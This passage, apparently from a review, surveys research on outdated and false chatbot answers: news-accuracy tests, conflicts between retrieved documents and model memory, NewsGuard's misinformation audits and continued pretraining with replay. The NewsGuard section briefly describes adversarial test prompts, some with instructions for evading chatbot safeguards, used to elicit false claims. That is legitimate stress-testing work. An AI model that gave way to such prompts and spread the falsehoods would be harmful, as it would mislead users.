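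The figure for outdated information is probably too low, because if a chatbot found last month's article and gave last month's number, the error could be counted in the second category instead. The classification is also approximate, since all three language models gave the same classification for only 54.5% of the errors.

Some answers in the second category were wrong only by the standard of the test. The BBC article was the reference, so the industry site's figure for Indian sailors counted as an error whether or not it was the better estimate. In another case, an article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, and a chatbot that chose the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles) was marked wrong.

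### Questions with false premises

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how such mistakes affect chatbots' answers, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One article reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the altered question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation, so a chatbot that chose 53% was wrong.

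On the unaltered questions, the four chatbots in this test scored 88–96%.

| Chatbot | Correct on altered questions | False premise flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did little better than the 17% expected from guessing and accepted the false premise in 64% of cases. Search can contribute to the error, because a query that contains the user's mistake tends to return pages about the same subject, and these may include the number given in one of the options.

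The scores probably exaggerate how often users would be misled. In its reasoning, Claude flagged 78% of the false premises, but it often failed to choose the right option. In an ordinary conversation, its written answer might have included the correction. The test was also small, and its designers chose the alterations to be hard to notice.

Chatbots did much better in a test by NPR, the US public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Fact-checkers often publish rebuttals of well-known propaganda, which a search can find, but no page rebuts a mistake that a researcher has just invented or a user has just made.

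### Older and obscure facts

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests for gaps in a model's memory more than for outdated knowledge, because the answers to its 4,326 questions should not change over time. In 2025, developers published SimpleQA scores for several models with and without search.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 9% | 88% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 38% | 90% |
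| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (DeepSeek) | 28% | 92% |

The scores with search for the two OpenAI models come from versions that the company had trained further for searching. Search almost eliminated the difference between the small model and the large one. It also did better than the stored indexes that Fang and colleagues built without the test's own source pages.

The scores without search are low partly because the test includes only questions that OpenAI's models had answered wrongly at least once. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the reference answers are wrong, so the scores with search are close to the highest achievable. Copies of the questions and answers are also online, so a chatbot with search could find them.

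Newer models have less to gain from search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% without it on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, so search could add at most 28 points. Search could add more on questions as obscure as those in the hardest tier of Li's test, provided that the search engine has indexed a page with the answer.

The search version of GPT-4o mini scored 88% on SimpleQA, which requires a written answer, but only 69% on the BBC test, even though each BBC question offered five options. The likely reason is that the answers to SimpleQA questions have been online for years, often on several pages, while a detail from this morning's news may appear in only one or two articles. A capable search tool may therefore be more accurate on long-established facts than on the latest news.

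### Tests by fact-checkers and broadcasters

Organisations that test chatbots on the public's own questions report more errors than most benchmarks do. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one such test with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31%, and accuracy in 20%.

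| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Some of the inaccurate answers were out of date. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), the chatbots had trouble with recent changes among European leaders and with the new pope. Leo XIV had been elected on 8 May, a few weeks before the test, and his election was so widely reported that a single search would have returned his name.

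Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first results of a newer test in October 2026. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, but that some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere in the country.

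In a separate trial on false claims circulating online, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often with a link to a Full Fact article. Live search could correct such errors only after somebody had published a correction.

Voting rules caused similar trouble before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary website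 had given comparable results.

### Why these error rates differ from benchmark scores

The 45% in the EBU study and the 5% error rate of the best chatbots on BBC questions measure different things. A multiple-choice question tests one fact, while an ordinary answer about the news may contain ten factual statements, and journalists can object to any of them. If each statement has a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, 26% of such answers will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). The EBU figure also includes answers with correct facts but missing or unsuitable sources, which accounts for most of Gemini's problems. The 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems is a fairer comparison, and is lower than the error rate of about 30% when chatbots answered BBC questions without options.

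The questions differ as well. Suzgun and colleagues wrote each question from an article that was already online, stated the date and asked precisely for a detail. A voter who asks "Can I still register?" may give neither a state nor a date, though the answer depends on both. A search may return official pages from several elections with different deadlines. Pages for one country or state can easily outrank those for another, which may also explain why chatbots gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom.

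Even clear questions are harder to answer accurately when the facts keep changing. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The number of World Cup hosts had been the same for years, but the death toll rose for weeks after the earthquake in March 2025, so many articles online gave figures that had been right when published but were now out of date.

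The age and version of the product matter too. The EBU tested free versions in mid-2025, which may use weaker models or search less often. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But model age cannot explain why chatbots still gave outdated voting information in the autumn of 2026.

None of these tests measures the error rate across everything people ask. Broadcasters and fact-checkers choose subjects where mistakes matter, and 22 or 30 questions are too few to represent the rest. Their results are most useful as evidence that a chatbot with search still sometimes gives outdated information. The tests don't show how often this happened because the chatbot didn't search and how often because it relied on an old page.

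### Publishers that block crawlers

A chatbot can read a page only if the publisher allows its crawler or the crawler ignores the publisher's restrictions. Publishers state these restrictions in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but a publisher can also block a crawler technically or go to court. Some developers run separate crawlers for different purposes. For example, OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect text for training and OAI-SearchBot to gather pages for search, so a publisher can block the first and allow the second.

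The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its articles without permission. These restrictions affected which sources chatbots cited for questions written entirely from BBC articles. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers who ran the BBC test, reports that 28.5% of Grok 4's answers linked to the BBC, compared with 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini never cited it. The researchers know of no agreement between the BBC and Grok's developer, xAI, and suggest that Grok's higher rate may come from more aggressive crawling.

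Blocking did not stop chatbots from answering correctly. Claude scored 90.4% without citing any BBC pages, because other sites reported the same facts. However, the BBC covers events that many other outlets also report. If only one local newspaper reports a council's decision and that newspaper blocks crawlers, a chatbot that obeys the block may find nothing, or only an older article about the same council. Blocking may have contributed to both main types of error in the BBC test, but the study could not separate its effect from that of poor searching.

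Licences also influence which publishers appear in chatbots' answers. Suzgun and colleagues cite an analysis by IPPR, a British think tank, which found no BBC sources in ChatGPT's answers about UK news and attributed this to licensing agreements. People who ask different chatbots the same question may therefore get answers based on different newspapers, for commercial reasons they cannot see.

The links in an answer don't reliably show where it came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* judged all eight AI search engines it compared to be bad at citing news. In the BBC test, GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. To check an answer, a reader has to open the linked page and see whether it contains the fact.

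## How models weigh retrieved text against what they learned

Suppose a search for the head of Alder Rail returns two pages. A magazine profile from 2024 names the old chief executive, and a company announcement from the end of August 2026 names the new one. The model's cutoff was in June, so its weights favour the old name, and it can still give that name even though the search found the new one.

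The model may give the new name, the old one, or both without choosing, or it may reply that it can't tell. To choose correctly, it has to recognise that both pages describe the same job, work out which one applies in October, and answer from that page even though the other page matches what the model learned in training. Preferring the newest page is a good rule here, but it can fail because a conference programme posted in September might still list the old chief executive. A recent page can also simply be wrong, in which case the model should ignore it. Always preferring documents or always preferring memory will therefore fail in some of these cases.

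### Documents with altered facts

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this choice by putting errors of known size into documents. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, years, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. Six models answered each question without the document, with the original, and with altered versions. For most numerical answers, the researchers multiplied the correct figure by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. For names, the changes ranged from slight to comical, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

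The original documents raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1%. The first two columns of figures below cover cases where the model had been right without the document and the document was wrong. The last column covers cases where only the document was right. The remaining answers matched neither source.

| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its own correct answer | Followed the correct document |
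|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed wrong ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore reject more wrong documents without also rejecting more correct ones.

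Wu and colleagues found that models followed a document less often when they were more confident in the answer they gave without it. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

The size of the error mattered too. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Rejecting implausible figures offers little protection against outdated pages, because an old fact, such as the name of Alder Rail's former chief executive, is usually plausible.

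Wu and colleagues compared the model's answers with and without the retrieved document and kept the one with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%, counting only cases in which the document or the model's own answer was right.

Answers taken from a document nearly always have high probabilities, so the researchers also tried comparing how each answer's probability ranked among the model's other answers from the same source. Suppose an answer from memory has a probability of 0.80, higher than 70% of the model's answers from memory, and the answer from the document has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40% of its answers from documents. The program keeps the answer from memory because it ranks higher. With this method, accuracy rose to 75.4%, and GPT-4o wrongly followed documents about a third as often as before. However, the rate at which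 it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

This method would probably make matters worse for Alder Rail. Most of the documents in ClashEval were wrong by design, so a method that relies more on memory scores better on it. But when the world has changed since the training cutoff, a model can be highly confident in an answer that used to be right.

### Newer models and the effect of instructions

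Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran a simpler test on newer models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. The test put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions from PopQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

These rates don't prove that models have become more credulous since ClashEval. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so in many cases there was no correct answer for the false sentence to replace. A person who makes a statement and then asks about it may also want the model to answer as if the statement were true.

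In another version, the model answered first, and the false sentence came in the user's next message. Claude and GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer about 85% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave it 95% of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 71% of the time for the most popular third. This fits the pattern ClashEval found, in which models are more likely to adopt retrieved text when they are less confident in their own answer.

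Instructions had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models gave the false answer every time when they were told to use only the document. When they were instead told that the document might contain errors and asked to answer from their own knowledge, the rate of false answers fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3.

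Telling a model to doubt documents helps when they are unreliable, but it would also lead the model to reject the announcement from Alder Rail. More elaborate remedies have a similar weakness. According to *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), existing methods for handling conflicts between a document and a model's weights still lean toward one or the other, regardless of which is right.

Documents may also have the least effect on the facts that need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents changed models' answers least on facts that vary over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the documents' effect better than the popularity of its subject did.

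### One outdated passage among current ones

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the Alder Rail situation directly in *HoH*, giving models old and new passages in the same input. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and picked out sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with the old and new answers. The collection contains 96,124 questions, and the researchers tested models on 10,000 of them.

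In the comparison below, the input always included the current passage and two passages on the same topic that didn't answer the question. The researchers then added one outdated passage and ordered the passages by relevance to the question. In the remaining cases, the model gave no definite answer.

| Model | Right, without → with outdated passage | Wrong, without → with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
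| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% → 80.8% | 4.3% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 68.5% | 4.9% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% → 53.7% | 4.1% → 19.9% |

Passages that were merely irrelevant did far less harm. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by less than half a point.

These losses occurred even though the researchers had given the model the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and had instructed it to prioritize the latest information. They also tried sorting the passages by date. Llama 70B answered 88.0% correctly with the newest passages first and 74.4% with the newest last, while Qwen 7B did better with the newest last, where its score rose from 40.8% to 61.7%. The order would have mattered little if the models had relied on the dates, so their answers evidently depended on where a passage appeared. Developers would have to test each model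 to find its best order.

Another remedy is to keep outdated documents out of the input. Ouyang and colleagues' search engine returned a current document in its top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. The test may exaggerate the difficulty of separating the two, because the outdated documents were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles and so were very similar to the current ones.

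Retrieving only the outdated passage could be worse than retrieving neither passage, because the models then often gave the old answer with confidence. When the search returned neither, they more often responded that they didn't know.

### Dates and periods of validity

An outdated document can cause a model to answer incorrectly a question it would otherwise get right. This could happen when an organisation switches to a newer model but keeps its old index. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents, and then gave it a genuine but outdated document.

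When given outdated documents with no instruction to trust them, 30% of Llama's answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong. An instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 was also vulnerable, changing 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right after seeing an outdated document. When the documents were current, the open models followed them in 97–100% of trials, so their problem was too little resistance to documents.

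To test whether dates help, the researchers took 50 of the reversals and showed models the same old document with two question dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. The models should have switched answers, but the dates alone made little difference. When the input also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less.

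The poor result with dates alone is partly due to missing information. Guidance from 2019 may still apply in 2026, and its date doesn't show whether anyone has replaced it. The operator of an index can supply that information, for example by marking the 2024 profile of Alder Rail as out of date from the end of August, but nobody does this systematically for the open web.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a reranker that considered a document's relevance, its date and any signs that a newer one had replaced it. When the dates were accurate, the reranker reduced the share of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. That reduction is modest compared with the 30–37% of answers that outdated documents spoiled even without an instruction to follow them.

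### Answering when the passages are not enough

A search may instead return several pages about Alder Rail, none of which names its chief executive. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied how models respond in such cases. They call retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. Human labellers judged the text sufficient for 55% of 115 difficult questions.

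| Model | Sufficient text: right / no answer / wrong | Insufficient text: right / no answer / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |

When the retrieved text was insufficient to answer a question, Claude and Gemini gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Retrieval also made models less likely to decline to answer in general. Claude declined 84.1% of the time without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is desirable, since the retrieved text often contained the answer, but some of the new answers were wrong.

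Withholding answers to questions for which the retrieved text is insufficient would also withhold many correct answers. On three standard tests, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of such questions. Sometimes the model had already learned the answer or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, and sometimes the text supplied one missing step.

Joren and colleagues therefore predicted errors with a formula that combined a smaller model's judgment of whether the text was sufficient with the main model's estimate of the probability that its own answer was right. The system then withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and test. Gemma 27B gained nothing on the hardest test.

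Training a model to decline was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions and replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know". On a test of multi-step questions, the share the model declined fell from 11.8% to about 1–2% after training, and the share it got wrong rose from 59.4% to about 75%. When it was trained on the same questions with all the original answers, it never declined. The 400 examples therefore had some effect, but not enough to offset the habit of answering that the model learned from the rest of the training.

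None of these methods would detect that the 2024 profile of Alder Rail was outdated. If the search returned only that page, the text would count as sufficient, because it names a chief executive.

### NewsGuard's audits

Since 2024, NewsGuard has measured how often chatbots repeat false claims and how often they decline to answer. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten provably false claims spreading online about politics, health, international affairs and companies. They test each claim with three prompts. One is a neutral question, one assumes that the claim is true, and one is designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards. An answer that repeats the claim counts as false even if it advises caution.

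The August figures come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the July figures come from its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The August debunking rates are 100% minus the other two rates.

| Response | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
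| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots gave more correct answers and more false ones. NewsGuard attributes the increase in false claims to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they had previously declined and exposed them to unreliable pages. Fewer refusals don't account for the whole increase, because the share of answered prompts that produced a false claim also rose, from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

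The July figures make the trend less certain. By then, chatbots had almost stopped declining to answer, but they repeated false claims only slightly more often than in August 2024. The rate then rose by 15 points in one month, which was nearly all of the year's increase. Each audit tests only ten claims, so the choice of claims can change the result considerably. In January 2026, the rate was more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

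Search can mislead a model that has no relevant knowledge of its own. A fabricated story from August 2025 accused Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, of comparing Moldovans to a flock of sheep. It came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Because the story was new, the chatbots' weights were unlikely to contain a correction. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact.

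The audits don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Every prompt concerns a known falsehood, and two thirds of the prompts either assume it is true or try to make the chatbot spread it. If one question in a thousand concerned such a claim, a 35% error rate would produce about one false answer per 2,900 questions. NewsGuard defends the loaded prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that some people use chatbots this way. NewsGuard also tests claims in the month they are spreading, before many corrections have appeared.

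Huo reported an NPR test of chatbots on foreign propaganda. The test left out the malicious prompts and used only neutral and leading questions. In about three quarters of cases, the chatbots debunked the false claims. Google objected that such questions are rare.

### Choosing more reliable sources

Search systems could reduce these errors by favouring reliable sources. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The models had to predict which of six ratings each claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, a 0-to-1 measure that gives each rating equal weight.

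Without documents, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's often failed to find useful pages. When the researchers supplied summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. This is close to a best case because the database covered the same fact-checks that the models had to predict.

Excluding bad sources is harder, because the same claims can reappear elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025, but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

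## Continued training on new web crawls

A search can find the name of Alder Rail's new chief executive, but it doesn't change the model's weights, which still make the old name more likely. Continued pretraining changes those weights by resuming next-token training on text collected since the cutoff.

### Preparing the new text

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web about once a month. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used crawls from 2024 and 2025 in which only 30–40% of the web addresses were not in any earlier crawl. The other pages had been crawled before, and their text may or may not have changed since.

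Developers extract the text of each page and filter out pages that consist mostly of advertising, menus or lists of keywords. Some also use a classifier to score the remaining pages. FineWeb-Edu, an open collection from Hugging Face, keeps pages that would help a reader learn about a topic and drops commercial and entertainment pages. This raises the average quality, but it might also remove pages that contain new information, such as a train operator's announcement of a new chief executive.

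The next step is to remove duplicates. A program compares short sequences of words, groups pages that are nearly identical and keeps one page from each group. Many developers do this only within each crawl, because comparing a new crawl with older ones can delete the updates. If only the chief executive's name has changed on Alder Rail's "About us" page, the program may treat the new version as a copy of the old one. Hugging Face also found that removing duplicates across crawls lowered the quality of FineWeb, the larger collection behind FineWeb-Edu. The remaining text had more advertising and garbled lists than the removed text, probably because good pages stay online for years and appear in many crawls.

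### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. During pretraining, developers usually raise it quickly from zero to a peak and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of the peak. If training then continues on new text at this final rate, the model adapts slowly because each step is small.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, recommend raising the rate to roughly its original peak and lowering it again, which they call re-warming and re-decaying. After a short warm-up, the rate at step *t* of the remaining *T* steps is

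*η*(*t*) = *η*_min + ½ (*η*_max − *η*_min) (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

With their peak of 0.0003 and minimum of 0.00003, the rate halfway through is 0.000165.

They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English dataset from 2020. They then continued training it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English dataset with similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Models whose learning rate was re-warmed and re-decayed predicted the new text better than models whose rate stayed constant, whether low or high. A higher peak rate helped a model learn more from the new text but made it forget more of the old. The length of the warm-up made no lasting difference.

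Developers can avoid re-warming by holding the learning rate at a fairly high constant value and lowering it only on a copy of the model intended for release. They then start the next update from the version with the high rate. DeepSeek did something similar to improve the coding ability of DeepSeek-V2. It resumed from a version saved before the rate had fallen and trained on 6 trillion more tokens.

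### Why learning new text can erase old facts

A network spreads each fact over many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts. A toy model with two weights shows why this causes forgetting. Each question is a pair of numbers, and the model's output is the dot product of the question and the weights. The weights start at (1, 0). An old question, (1, 0), correctly produces 1. A new question, (0.6, 0.8), should produce −1 but produces 0.6.

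Training on the new question alone moves the weights in the direction that changes that question's output fastest, until they reach (0.04, −1.28). The new question now correctly produces −1, but the old question produces 0.04 instead of 1. The training program never checked the old answer, so it did nothing to preserve it.

Weights of (1, −2) would give both correct outputs, and training on both questions produces those weights. Replay works the same way, because training on old text along with the new penalizes changes that worsen predictions of the old text.

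The damage depends on how much the two questions overlap. If their dot product were zero, learning one would not affect the other. Some overlap is likely even in a large model. Smith and colleagues suggested that the same kind of interference explains errors about rare facts.

### How much replay is enough

Ibrahim and colleagues varied the share of replayed text while keeping total training constant. With 5% replay in the English update, the model trained on 285 billion new tokens and 15 billion old ones. The table shows their results for the 405-million-parameter model, converted to perplexity. That model's perplexity on the old text was 8.8 before the update.

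| Share of old text | English update: old text | English update: new text | German update: old text | German update: new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 12.2 | 35.2 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 12.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Retrained from scratch on both | 8.8 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 3.5 |

Without replay, the German update quadrupled perplexity on the old English text, an example of catastrophic forgetting. Using 1% replay of old text prevented most of the damage and barely affected how well the model learned German. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% replay for the English update and 25% for the German one, because a bigger change in the data causes more forgetting.

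Retraining from scratch used 600 billion tokens for the English pair, twice as many as the update. With 5% replay, the updated model came close to the retrained one on both datasets. The same was true of a model with about 10 billion parameters. Without replay, this larger model forgot slightly less than the small one.

These experiments provide little evidence about staleness. SlimPajama is newer than the Pile, but the two datasets overlap, and the researchers did not test whether the models had learned about recent events.

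### The Online Language Modelling project

Hugging Face's Online Language Modelling (OLM) project aimed to keep releasing up-to-date versions of well-known small models. According to its model cards, the models were meant to have information about events such as a presidential election right after they happened. The project released versions of GPT-2, which generates text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, for October and December 2022.

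The project trained each model from scratch, although its name suggests that it updated existing weights. Hugging Face's *Online Language Modelling Training Pipeline* reports training GPT-2 on 300 billion tokens and RoBERTa on 410 billion, which took five to six days for each model on a machine with 16 graphics processors. The December models used cleaned snapshots of Common Crawl and Wikipedia from that month. Starting from random weights avoids forgetting, but every new version has to learn everything again.

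According to OLM, its December RoBERTa scored higher than the original BERT, a similar model trained with about the same amount of computation, on seven of nine language tests. It had mixed results on one test and did much worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical (0.28 against 0.59). OLM's December GPT-2 was significantly better than the original GPT-2 on nine of 20 tests and significantly worse on one, according to its model card.

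None of these tests measured knowledge of recent events. They show that a model trained on a newer crawl can match an older one at general language tasks, but not that it is more up to date. The data and training methods also differed from the originals, so newer text may not explain the improvements.

The project did not keep up its schedule. Its list of models shows no changes after January 2023, and the RoBERTa model that OLM labels "latest" is the December 2022 version. Its data software stayed in use longer, and Fang and colleagues used it for one of their Wikipedia indexes.

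### Eleven years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of updating a model more than a hundred times. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first of 114 Common Crawl crawls, dated May 2013 to July 2024, then updated it on each later crawl in order. In the longer runs, each update used about 3 billion tokens, which brought total training to 440 billion tokens.

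For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, one about every two years, each on all the crawls available at the time. Together, the models used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the updated model.

The table shows perplexity relative to the last retrained model, which was trained on text from all 114 crawls. "Older crawls" is the average for text from before each update, and "current crawl" is the average for text from the same month as the update.

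| Method | Older crawls | Current crawl |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| No replay, with a lower peak learning rate at each update | +6.0% | −0.2% |
| No replay, with a penalty for changing important weights | +5.7% | +1.1% |
| Half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Half replay, with a lower peak rate at each update | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| Equal shares from every crawl so far | +0.1% | +4.5% |
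| Retraining every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% |

Adjusting the learning rate reduced forgetting only modestly, as did elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for older text. Penalising changes to the model's predictions made almost no difference. Replay was far more effective, but giving every crawl an equal share left too little new text in each update. By July 2024, less than 1% of each update came from the current crawl.

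The retrained models did worse on current text than the models with half replay because the most recent retrained model could be almost two years old. Updating saves computation when a developer needs a reasonably current model throughout the eleven years, because they can update one model instead of starting again seven times. If they only need a model in July 2024, they would do better to train once from scratch, which took 220 billion tokens in this study, half as many as the updated model used.

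Li and colleagues also found that the best peak learning rate for a monthly update without replay was one-thirtieth of the original peak. Ibrahim and colleagues had recommended returning to about the original level. The difference is probably due to the size of the updates, since Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 200 billion or more new tokens at once.

### Why the best amount of replay varies

Replay helped with some subjects and hurt with others. The figures in the next table are again relative to the final retrained model and cover text from around the time of each update.

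| Test text | No replay | Half replay | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Stack Overflow programming answers | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% |

The crawls from before 2016 turned out to be the most valuable for mathematics, where a good explanation written in 2014 is just as useful ten years later. NumPy, a library for numerical computing, dates from well before the first crawl. But PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, came out in 2016, so the earliest crawls contain nothing about it. Replaying those crawls takes up training that could have gone to pages about the current version of PyTorch.

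On Wikipedia, by contrast, models were often best at predicting the names in a month's articles several years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay. Later crawls repeat most lasting facts, so a model gets many more chances to learn them. For an organisation that mainly wants to keep general knowledge current, forgetting may therefore be less serious than the perplexity figures for old web pages suggest.

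All these figures measure prediction. Li and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy, but the results at this scale were too noisy to be useful.

### Updating six open models

Öncel and colleagues tested accuracy directly. They further trained six open models from three families on FineWeb-Edu pages crawled between each model's cutoff and June 2025. The cutoff was December 2023 for five models and August 2024 for Gemma 3 1B. One version of the training data had 6 billion tokens from the highest-scoring pages, and a broader version had 40 billion.

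The researchers used Daily Oracle, the test built from each day's news, and split its questions at each model's cutoff. They scored the answers by macro F1, which here gives each possible answer equal weight.

| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Change after cutoff | Change before cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
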